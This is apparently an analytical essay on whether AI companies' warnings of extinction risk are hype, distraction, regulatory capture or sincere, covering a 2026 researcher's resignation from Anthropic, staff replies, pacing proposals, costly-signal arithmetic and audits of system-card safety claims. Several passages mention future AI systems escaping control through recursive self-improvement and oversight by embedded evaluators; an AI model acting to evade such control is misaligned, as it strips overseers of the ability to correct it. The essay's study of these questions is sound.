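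The resemblance is weaker than Bender suggests. People who campaign for a pause don't think AI is inevitable, since their campaign would then be pointless. Two opposed groups can also share a belief because it is true. Supporters and opponents of a nuclear power station, for example, agree that it will generate a lot of electricity. Bender and Hanna therefore need to show that AI is much weaker than both sides think. Bender told KQED that the technology "doesn't do what it's being sold to do", and the pair have called language models "spicy autocomplete". But OpenAI's Astra has since reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, which is evidence against their view.

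Another of Bender's points has held up better. She describes a sales technique she calls "citations to the future", in which people excuse AI's faults by saying that later versions will be much better. She says nobody defends a car that gets 35 miles to the gallon by saying a later one will get 50. Warnings about future models have the same weakness, because the public has to take the predicted capabilities on trust. By the time anyone can test them, the companies have already received whatever attention the prediction brought.

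### Whether the companies mean to advertise

Some critics go further and say that the companies frighten people on purpose. In Thomas Germain's April 2026 BBC article "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them", Bender described the warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", as quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that the companies have a financial motive, since stories of rogue AI agents win press coverage and impress potential investors.

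The charge is more convincing when a critic can point to a particular exaggeration. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) gives an example from the GPT-4 system card, in which OpenAI told a frightening story about the model but left out the prompts and interventions of the people running the test. Readers came away thinking the model had done more by itself than it had. The article suggests a motive, calling such stories perhaps "the best advertising money can't buy", but the omission is a fault whatever the reason.

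These critics have shown that companies can benefit from fear, but they have not shown that the companies planned it. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that experts with no AI company to promote, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, give the same warnings.

Serazio's version avoids this difficulty because he thinks the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". When Coxon resigned he wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio replies that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising", and that the risks can be real and so can the rewards of a trillion-dollar stock market listing. This is easier to defend than a charge of deliberate marketing, but Serazio is accusing the companies only of attracting attention, not of exaggerating. It is hard to see how anyone could warn people about a very powerful technology without telling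 them that it is powerful.

Newport thinks the companies have behaved badly, and calls what they do "doom trolling". If they believe their products might cause widespread harm, he argues, the only moral course is to stop at once and try to stop everyone else. If they don't, he says, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" to enrich a few shareholders. He wants them to behave like ordinary consumer companies by explaining the benefits of their products, justifying the costs and saying they don't intend to cause existential damage.

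The dilemma leaves out Anthropic's argument that a developer that stopped alone would only help less careful ones. There are good objections to that argument, but a person can believe it without being a cynic.

Newport's advice could also lead companies to conceal risks. One of his readers commented that fossil fuel companies in the 1970s also knew that their business posed grave risks, and went to great lengths to hide it. A company that followed the advice while privately expecting a catastrophe would be doing much the same, and could fairly be accused of overstating its products' safety.

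### Distraction from present harms

Sarah Shoker makes a version of the distraction argument when she complains that existential risk draws attention away from dangers such as AI weapons. "Once again we're talking about existential risk," she said in the article carried by ABC News, and she thinks the industry is more comfortable discussing unproven threats. The article lists other neglected subjects, including the environmental effects of data centres, mass surveillance and the hacking incidents of that summer. The hacking incidents don't fit her argument well, because people who warn about losing control of AI often bring them up.

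*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with cigarette companies. In December 1953, American tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. Other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril, who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI executives have found a new method, turning attention from present harms to possible future ones. He says that even the nuclear industry always played down its dangers.

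Kayser-Bril's main evidence comes from Europe. When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, it did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Some months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

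This shows that the executives' language reached the top of the Commission, but not that it weakened the law. ChatGPT had also appeared in the meantime, and European AI companies were themselves lobbying for lighter rules. The final Act also imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models, which the 2021 proposal had not. Kayser-Bril himself thinks it unlikely that the executives agreed on a strategy at a secret meeting. He thinks they more likely noticed how well the message worked and kept using it.

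Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument formally:

- Premise 1: Talk of existential risk from AI (a) increases hype and investment, (b) leads technology executives to dominate policy discussions while calling for self-regulation, (c) leads AI companies to frame public debate around future risks, and (d) leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI.
- Premise 2: If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
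- Conclusion: It distracts from those harms.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to dispute its premises. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They agree that AI executives are prominent in policy discussions, but executives in other industries have long been prominent too, usually while playing down risks. They find little sign that AI companies prefer to talk about the future. In 2024, for instance, Google took an image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. As for politicians, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks.

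Premise 2 depends on attention being fixed, so that attention to extinction reduces attention to discrimination or fraud. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this, citing evidence that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of existential risk increased. They add that more investment could fund work on both kinds of problem. They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported", but allow that some distraction may occur.

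Their criticism is stronger on the missing evidence than on the argument itself. Premise 1 requires all four effects, so it fails if any one of them does, but an actual critic might need only one. Executives could dominate a policy debate, and crowd out everyone else's concerns, without a single extra dollar reaching their companies. Finding no evidence of an effect is also different from looking for it in a controlled study and finding nothing. (Risto Uuk, one of the authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the defence has an interested party too.)

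### Rules that favour the companies giving the warnings

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then at the White House, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

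Trump's AI advisor accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" in reply to an essay by Jack Clark, one of the company's founders. Clark had called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and urged companies to be open about what they were building, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Clark found the accusation "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

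Sacks repeated the charge in September 2026, after Amodei proposed that the leading companies slow down together and let outside evaluators check on them. He told the companies to stop pretending that METR, which Amodei had named as a possible evaluator, was independent, because it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". He wrote that if they insisted on a regulatory framework of their own, it would be "just another bid for regulatory capture", as quoted in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). He also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026).

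The economic reasoning behind the charge is sound. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half. The large company might well welcome the law. But if legislators exempt small developers, the whole cost falls on large ones, including any that asked for the law. Whether a proposal amounts to regulatory capture therefore depends much more on its details than on its supporters' motives. Anthropic told the Associated Press that it has been calling for regulation for several years. This shows that the company is consistent, but its proposals could still be unfair to competitors.

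People can also worry about regulatory capture without sharing Sacks's dislike of regulation. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks it foolish to claim that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the job to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Kayser-Bril and Sacks both accuse the companies of using fear to get what they want from governments, but Kayser-Bril thinks fear helped them escape regulation, while Sacks thinks it has led to too much of it. Each could be right about a different law. But if weak and strict laws both count as proof that fear served the companies, the theory can't be tested.

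### How fear of AI recruited some of its builders

Warnings may also have sped up AI development by persuading people to start AI companies. Writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for years that machines could become far more intelligent than people and might then destroy them. Some readers concluded that such machines were coming and that careful people had better build them first, so the risk became what Seymour calls "the justification" for building them.

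This argument assumes that the people who gave the warnings and those who acted on them were sincere, and some of the founders have made statements that support it. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks). Altman credited him with getting many people interested in the subject, helping DeepMind get funding and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, used to say that climate change would not kill everyone but that AI "could render humanity extinct", according to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which Seymour quotes. Seymour adds that such fears were part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had bought.

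Amodei's concern about AI risk is well documented. Alexander links to a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion in which Amodei, Yudkowsky and others debated how to deal with the danger of superintelligence. Amodei did not work in the technology industry at the time. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* "I mainly work on safety". He said he feared an arms race in which companies would let safety slide, and hoped they could cooperate instead.

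That year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested that OpenAI build a coalition of laboratories to avoid such a race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

Alexander uses this history to argue that Amodei's warnings are not a sales technique, and it is good evidence for that. It also fits the recruitment argument well, because Amodei feared an arms race and then founded one of the leading competitors in it.

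We don't know what would have happened without the warnings. Founders may overstate how much high-minded worries influenced their decisions, and Brockman's question suggests that money and winning would have been enough to motivate some of them. Google and other large companies had commercial reasons to develop AI anyway. Even if the warnings did help create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, they did so by convincing a few readers that advanced AI was possible when hardly anyone else thought so. Another warning in 2026, when investors already know that AI is valuable, might have no such effect.

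### What would count against the view

A critic who treats companies' warnings as hype and their reassurances as a cover-up has to explain what an honest company would say. Each version of the argument can be tested, but in a different way.

| Version | What the companies must believe or intend | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Criti-hype (Vinsel, Bender and Hanna) | Nothing in particular | Independent tests confirm the powers that the warnings describe |
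| Deliberate marketing (Germain, Marx) | They mean the warnings to sell AI | Internal documents show sales staff opposing the warnings and losing the argument |
| Advertising, intended or not (Serazio) | Nothing in particular | Companies that warn attract no more money than similar ones that don't |
| Doom trolling (Newport) | They disbelieve the warnings, or believe them and carry on | Companies stop work they consider dangerous, at great cost, and press others to stop |
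| Distraction (Shoker, Kayser-Bril) | Nothing in particular | Attention to present harms holds steady or grows as warnings increase |
| Regulatory capture (Sacks) | They want rules that hurt competitors | The rules they support cost them more than their smaller rivals |
| Recruitment | The founders sincerely feared AI | Records from the time show that they would have started their companies anyway |

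The effect of warnings on investment is hard to measure because developers tend to give their loudest warnings when they have a strong new model, and investors may be responding to the model. A fair test would compare two developers that release equally good models, only one of which issues a warning. If that developer's funding rises by 50% and the silent developer's by 45%, the warning can account for only about 5 percentage points of the rise. If the silent developer's funding rises by 60% instead, the warning may have put investors off.

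No two real companies are that closely matched. Warnings that come without a product, as Coxon's did, are a cleaner test, and researchers can use share prices around those dates to see how investors reacted within days. To test whether warnings distract people from present harms, researchers can run survey experiments in which some people read about extinction, others read about something else, and everyone then rates the harms that AI does now.

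Evidence of intent will be harder to get. The public learned how tobacco executives had planned their campaign largely because lawsuits forced the companies to hand over internal documents. Similar documents from an AI company could show whether its marketing department asked for the warnings or urged the chief executive to tone them down.

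## The view that warnings are sincere and work against hype

Other people think that those who give the warnings believe them, that some have suffered for speaking out, and that the warnings probably reduce enthusiasm for AI. The fullest recent test of this view came in September 2026, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic and several colleagues who stayed said publicly that he was right.

### Coxon's resignation and the replies

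On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he was leaving the industry. By Stanciuc's summary, Coxon argued that the companies' safety work is inadequate to the pressure it operates under, though he did not call it a sham. Stanciuc also reports his argument that researchers who can see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Coxon thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

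In a post quoted by the blogger paddo in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), he wrote that a solution "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", but he did not demand an immediate halt. He also urged other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt, and the next day he gave a financial reason to believe him. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. He still had shares in OpenAI. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make it do so. His resignation is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic was already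 releasing models too early.

The message was old, as Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, but far more people saw it this time. By 13 September the first post had 169 million views. paddo counted 6 million for Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI, which was also over safety. paddo thinks Coxon's message reached more people because people still working at the companies confirmed it in their replies.

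Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote the reply that attracted the most attention. He said that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Fortune (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also confirmed some of Coxon's assertions. Marks said commercial pressure was one reason companies kept going. At OpenAI, the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution", and two safety researchers said in a personal capacity that the laboratories should slow down.

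City AM reported that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low but was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build increasingly capable successors. Saying that the current Claude posed little danger would be an odd way to make it sound formidable, and even more so when he added that his employer did not know how to control future models. However, this does not rule out a promotional effect, because investors buy a share of future models as well as present ones.

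Anthropic's official response did not contradict either man. It said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", had always been open about the risks, and wanted a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to pace its releases together. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." paddo objects that the two men agreed only about the danger. Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban, but Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training.

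Politicians responded quickly too. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). In Britain, Darren Jones called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. He wrote that some people feared the end of humanity and others saw marketing hype before the companies went public, but that "either way, governments must now step in."

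Sceptics noticed the timing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people took Hubinger's post for either a communications blunder or "a calculated dose of fear marketing" before Anthropic's listing. The Wall Street Journal had also published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before Coxon's posts appeared, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the posts within 15 minutes. paddo regards this as an ordinary press embargo. The timing suggests that somebody planned the publicity, but a person with a sincere warning has good reason to seek publicity, and nothing in the timing suggests that Anthropic was involved.

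### Warnings from people with less to sell

Some warnings are too old to have been advertisements for current products. Turing and Wiener gave theirs before there was an AI industry, and Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, eight years before he helped found Anthropic. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before the founding of OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By November 2023, when ChatGPT was a worldwide success, he was saying, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct."

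If Altman's warnings had been a way of selling AI, we would expect them to have grown louder once he had something to sell. A cynic could reply that fear helped him attract researchers and donors in 2015, and that he dropped it when he needed customers. That is possible, but it would mean that customers don't respond well to fear. Other technology executives whose companies sell AI and know a great deal about advertising seem to have reached the same conclusion. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta dismissed fears of an AI takeover as "more hysterical" than valid in 2016.

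Academics who warn about AI have less to gain from a high valuation than developers do. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. Academics can still benefit from attention and research grants, but they don't need anyone to buy a particular model.

Current and former employees of AI companies take a risk when they criticise them. In 2024 a group of them asked the companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks. Their letter, reported by The Hill, said, "Some of us reasonably fear various forms of retaliation." Not all critics who resign leave the industry. Leike now works at Anthropic, so his resignation from OpenAI gave a competitor a well-known researcher. Coxon said he was leaving the industry.

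The best evidence about motives concerns the pause letter of March 2023. In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails to the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and to nearly all the early ones from MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people.

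Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. Their worries included misinformation, lost jobs, unhealthy attachment to chatbots and the concentration of power in a few companies. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". The roboticist Alan Winfield wanted to attract the attention of regulators, who he said would make a difference where a thousand signatures would not.

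These answers count against the idea that the signatories were promoting AI, and against treating every signatory as an expert who expected extinction. Some people signed a more alarming text than they would have written because they thought the alarm would do some good. Critics who call the letter exaggerated can therefore cite some of its signatories, even though those signatories acted in good faith.

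The sample was small, and about three-quarters of the people contacted did not contribute. Struckman and Kupiec, who wrote the study for a university course, acknowledge its "unabashed sampling bias". The study can show that motives varied, but not how common each motive was among all the signatories. It also provides little evidence about company executives, who had different things to gain and lose.

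### Belief, accuracy and effect

People arguing about warnings tend to confuse whether the speaker believes the warning, whether it is accurate, and what effect it has. Answering one of these questions settles very little about the others. A burglar-alarm salesman may invent a crime wave to frighten a customer, unaware that there really are burglars in the area, in which case his warning is insincere but accurate. His neighbour might sincerely fear burglars who don't exist and sell just as many alarms by talking about them.

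Hubinger appears to mean his estimate, and it is newsworthy that the person in charge of the problem is so worried. But his sincerity doesn't make the estimate reliable, and nobody can derive it from a record of past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. paddo calls it "a belief, not a measurement". Axios explains that inside a laboratory, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology. Most people, who would refuse to board an aeroplane with those odds, hear something closer to a safety engineer's figure.

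Other well-known estimates add less support than they seem to. Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Amodei has given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters that leave most people alive. People who make such estimates also read and talk to one another, so their figures are not independent evidence.

Evidence that a warning is sincere doesn't show that it is accurate. A warning about what models can do now can be checked against tests and incidents such as the July break-ins. A warning about superintelligence rests on arguments about how fast AI will improve and whether alignment methods will keep up, and the speaker's motives don't affect whether those arguments are sound. Researchers who want to know a warning's effects have to study how investors, customers and governments react, which may have little to do with what the speaker wanted.

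### What a costly warning tells us

Costly signals help with only one of the three questions, the question of belief. A costly signal is a statement or act that is informative because it would put an insincere speaker at a significant disadvantage. The figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose there are 100 sincere companies and 100 insincere ones. Warnings are free and bring publicity, so 90 of the sincere companies and 60 of the insincere ones issue them. Of the 150 companies that warn, 90 are sincere, so a warning raises the chance that a company is sincere only from 50% to 60%.

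Now suppose that any company that warns loses a large contract. The 90 sincere companies still warn because they think the matter is important enough, but only 10 of the insincere ones do. So 90% of the companies that warn are sincere.

The general rule is:

*odds of sincerity after the warning = odds before × p / q*

Here *p* is the proportion of sincere companies that warn and *q* is the proportion of insincere ones. The free warning multiplies the odds by 90/60, or 1.5, and the costly one by 90/10, or 9. How far that takes us depends on what we thought beforehand:

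| Chance of sincerity before the warning | After a free warning | After a costly warning |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 69% |
| 50% | 60% | 90% |
| 80% | 86% | 97% |

People who already distrust AI companies have little reason to change their minds when a company issues a warning that requires no sacrifice from it. This may be why each new essay about AI risk convinces so few sceptics.

A costly warning is stronger evidence of sincerity than a free one only if the cost discourages insincere speakers more than sincere ones. If losing the contract halved the rate of warnings in both groups, to 45% among sincere speakers and 30% among insincere ones, a warning would still multiply the odds of sincerity by only 1.5. Repeated warnings also add less evidence than they might seem to. Three independent free warnings would multiply the odds by about 3.4, but three essays by the same chief executive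 are not independent, since whatever led him to write the first probably led him to write the others.

### A resignation, an essay and a conditional offer

Coxon's resignation is close to the costly case. If he had cared only about money, he could have waited two months, collected his shares and then resigned. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which is true, but he also owned OpenAI shares, which would gain value if warnings make AI companies more valuable, as the hype argument holds. He may also value fame. These are reasons to lower the multiplier somewhat, but a company is unlikely to promote itself by having a departing employee call it irresponsible.

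Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, so they gave up less than Coxon. They risked annoying their employer in the run-up to its listing, but Amodei agreed a few days later, which suggests the risk was small.

A chief executive risks much less by publishing an essay. In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a warning of about 20,000 words (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). Axios covered it from an advance copy in *Behind the Curtain* (2026). An insincere chief executive could have published the same essay and received the same coverage. The essay might have alarmed some customers or brought regulation closer, but Amodei's conversations of 2013 are better evidence of his sincerity, and the essay adds little to them.

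The offer to slow down if others do is harder to judge, partly because two documents have similar names. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is the July statement in which employees of several companies asked for tools to slow the field. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. Amodei signed the statement, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, so junior employees at Anthropic or OpenAI risked little by signing.

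*We Must Pace the Frontier* sets out Amodei's three-step plan. Anthropic committed to the first step, embedded evaluators, without waiting for others. The second, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, requires the other companies in democratic countries to join, and the third requires an understanding with authoritarian governments. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This makes the plan more attractive, but it also makes Amodei's support for it weaker evidence of sincerity, because an insincere company could easily make an offer designed not to hurt its business.

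However, a sincere company would also make a conditional offer. In the earlier example, two invented developers each gained $50 million if both tested their models, but one that skipped the test alone gained $150 million. If both chief executives are frightened, and each counts the danger from an untested launch by either company as a $120 million loss, launching untested against a careful rival gains only $30 million instead of $50 million. Each therefore prefers to test as long as the other does. But if the rival is going to launch untested anyway, testing won't remove the danger and will lose the careful company customers.

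Frightened companies that will slow down together but not alone are in what game theorists call an assurance game. Insincere companies can also offer to slow down if others do, so the offer is weak evidence of sincerity until someone accepts it. Karpf reported that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's plan. The more firmly they commit, the harder it will be for Anthropic to back out, and the better its choice will show whether it was sincere.

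Steps that Anthropic has taken alone are better evidence. On 30 November Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted it. He also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. He called six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, the delay was a real sacrifice, but outsiders can't easily check when the training would otherwise have begun.

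Azeem Azhar, who invests in AI and writes about it, proposed another test. In a post quoted by SiliconANGLE, he wrote that if Anthropic was intellectually honest, the risk of extinction had better appear in the prospectus for its listing. When the prospectus came out in October, it mentioned existential risk only briefly, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### How warnings could reduce hype

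Warnings could reduce the excitement around AI in several ways, most directly by leading to regulation. A warning can make AI seem more powerful and still make AI companies worth less, if investors think governments are more likely to restrict sales. Suppose, with invented figures, that investors expect a developer to earn $100 billion if governments let it sell its models, and think there is a 90% chance that they will. They value the business at $90 billion. A frightening warning then persuades them that the models are stronger than they thought, and they raise the expected earnings to $130 billion. If the warning also cuts the chance of permission to 60%, the value falls to $78 billion, but if it cuts the chance only to 80%, the value rises to $104 billion.

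Warnings may also deter customers. If a developer admits it has no plan for controlling its future models, a hospital has a reason not to build its records system around them. The effect is probably weaker when the speaker adds, as Hubinger did, that today's models are low risk, because the hospital can buy a current model and put off worrying about future ones.

Warnings can also help companies justify slowing down. A chief executive who delays a model has to explain the lost sales to shareholders, which is easier if they have already heard that the danger is serious. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist who signed the 2023 letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that it "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". He believed companies had slowed down because of it, but admitted that this was impossible to know.

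John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a related reason for signing the July statement. He wrote that it helped to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. It matters in an assurance game because a frightened company will slow down only if it expects its rivals to, and it can't expect that while it thinks they are unafraid. Coxon wrote that executives "express fear privately" while sounding sensible in the press. If their rivals don't know about that fear, companies that would all prefer to slow down keep racing.

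Anthropic's training delay and pause on releases became public after the September warnings. That fits the idea that warnings made caution easier, but the July break-ins would also explain these decisions, as would a wish to look responsible while Congress considers new rules.

Finally, a warning can correct hype, if hype means exaggeration. Companies that advertise AI as a dependable assistant encourage people to assume that its makers understand and control it. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence contradicts that assumption, though it may also make AI seem more powerful.

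### Sincere people and sales pitches

A sincere warning can still help to sell something. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but thinks it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because he was not worried enough to delay going public. In Karpf's view, every part of Amodei's plan benefits Anthropic. For instance, it would require other companies to adopt kinds of testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Quartz read the January essay as both a warning and "a positioning statement".

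Selective publicity can make a company look good even if nobody lies. If ten employees each have a sincere worry, five of the worries might make the company look powerful and responsible, and the other five might make it look careless. If the press office promotes only the first five, the public hears only honest opinions but still gets a flattering picture. We can check whether a company does this by looking at how it treats unflattering warnings. Anthropic responded to Coxon's warning by praising its own safeguards, but Hubinger was able to endorse the warning in public, and Amodei said on television that he mostly agreed with it.

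When a warning promotes the company that issues it, the promotion is often in the remedy. Amodei wrote of AI's risks in November that with the right choices "we can make them very small". Lotz describes the essay as presenting Anthropic as a torchbearer for responsible development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Amodei has to believe that careful work can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front. Amodei could be honest about the danger and still be too easily convinced that his own company is the answer. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but the people who would have to reach that conclusion have a lot to lose by it.

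The objection succeeds against anyone who treats sincerity as a reason to trust a company's proposals. It is a much weaker argument that the warnings are exaggerated or that the speakers should have kept quiet. A sincere employee who stayed silent to avoid helping the company's marketing would withhold information the public needs, and would help the company in a different way.

It is more useful to examine the proposals themselves, as Karpf does with embedded evaluators. He asks who will pay them, given that he sees Anthropic advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn a fifth of what the employees they work beside earn, he expects them to end up applying for jobs at Anthropic. If they earn as much, he thinks the money will come from funders who are deeply invested in the company. He compares the evaluators' position to that of Arthur Andersen, the auditor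 that failed to stop fraud at the energy company Enron, and concludes that such monitoring works only when a government requires it. Amodei also wants governments to require embedded evaluators, but a legal requirement would not by itself settle who pays them.

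## Whether published documents support the safety claims

A sincere company can still be wrong about its models, so its safety claims need evidence. Most outsiders get nearly all of that evidence from system cards. To check a claim in a card, a reader has to trace the reasoning from test result to threshold to conclusion and note what is missing at each step.

### One claim from test to conclusion

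Anthropic claims that Claude Mythos 5.1 falls below CB-2, the company's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It based this claim mainly on ratings by scientists who had worked with the model, including a median of 2 out of 4 from the biologists.

To judge the ratings, a reader would need to know how many biologists took part, who chose them, what they asked the model to do and whether Anthropic had switched off the safeguards. The reader would also need to know what rating would have put the model over the threshold, and whether Anthropic decided that before seeing the answers. If it didn't, a median of 3 might have led to the same verdict. The conclusion partly depends on how much weight Anthropic gave the two chemists who ranked the model with experts. Repeating the exercise would require a copy of the model without safeguards, which the public can't get.

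Outsiders were able to repeat a test from an older system card, and they got a different result. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its new model o3 had scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the same as its previous model, o1. The test asks a model to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) explain in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that OpenAI used an easier version, in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a version in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier version probably no longer distinguished between strong models.

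OpenAI did nothing improper. It stated which version it had used, SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, and the 59% figure was accurate. But a reader who concluded from it that o3 was no better than o1 at virology would have been wrong, and OpenAI had not explained how its choice of version might affect the result.

### What auditors of the cards found

Reed and colleagues reviewed three reports from the spring of 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They checked how the reports described each chemical or biological test against STREAM, a checklist of what outsiders need to know to interpret such a test. McCaslin led the work on the checklist, which came out after the three reports. For most tests, two of the three reviewers scored the report separately, then all three settled any differences. They sent the results to the companies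 for comment.

Eight of the 23 checklist items were fully satisfied by at least one report, and another eight were partly satisfied by at least one. No report satisfied the remaining seven. The documentation for any single test satisfied far fewer items than this combined total. OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable items for its best-documented test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic satisfied at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. These were some of the most detailed reports available, so the industry average was probably lower.

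Some of the gaps made the results hard to interpret. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors the model. The original report showed that the model was improving, but not that it had reached expert level.

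Anthropic's Opus 4 report included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan something. The small number of questions also makes scores imprecise. On the usual statistical assumptions, a score of 50% on 33 questions has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way.

No developer said concretely what result would have proved its conclusion wrong, which was the most serious omission. A developer that doesn't specify this can explain away almost any score. In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, similarly found that the companies' evaluation reports mostly did not justify their conclusions, because they seldom explained why a model's results, which often looked strong, showed that it was safe.

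Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, a study for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, audited safety claims more broadly. It assessed whether an outsider could validate each of 61 claims, drawn from 16 public documents by 12 developers, using only the information released with it. The scoring rubric had six fields, all about whether someone else could reproduce the result. Only about 13 claims (21%) passed. The rest failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the developer had not fully described how it ran the test, or outsiders lacked access to what the test required.

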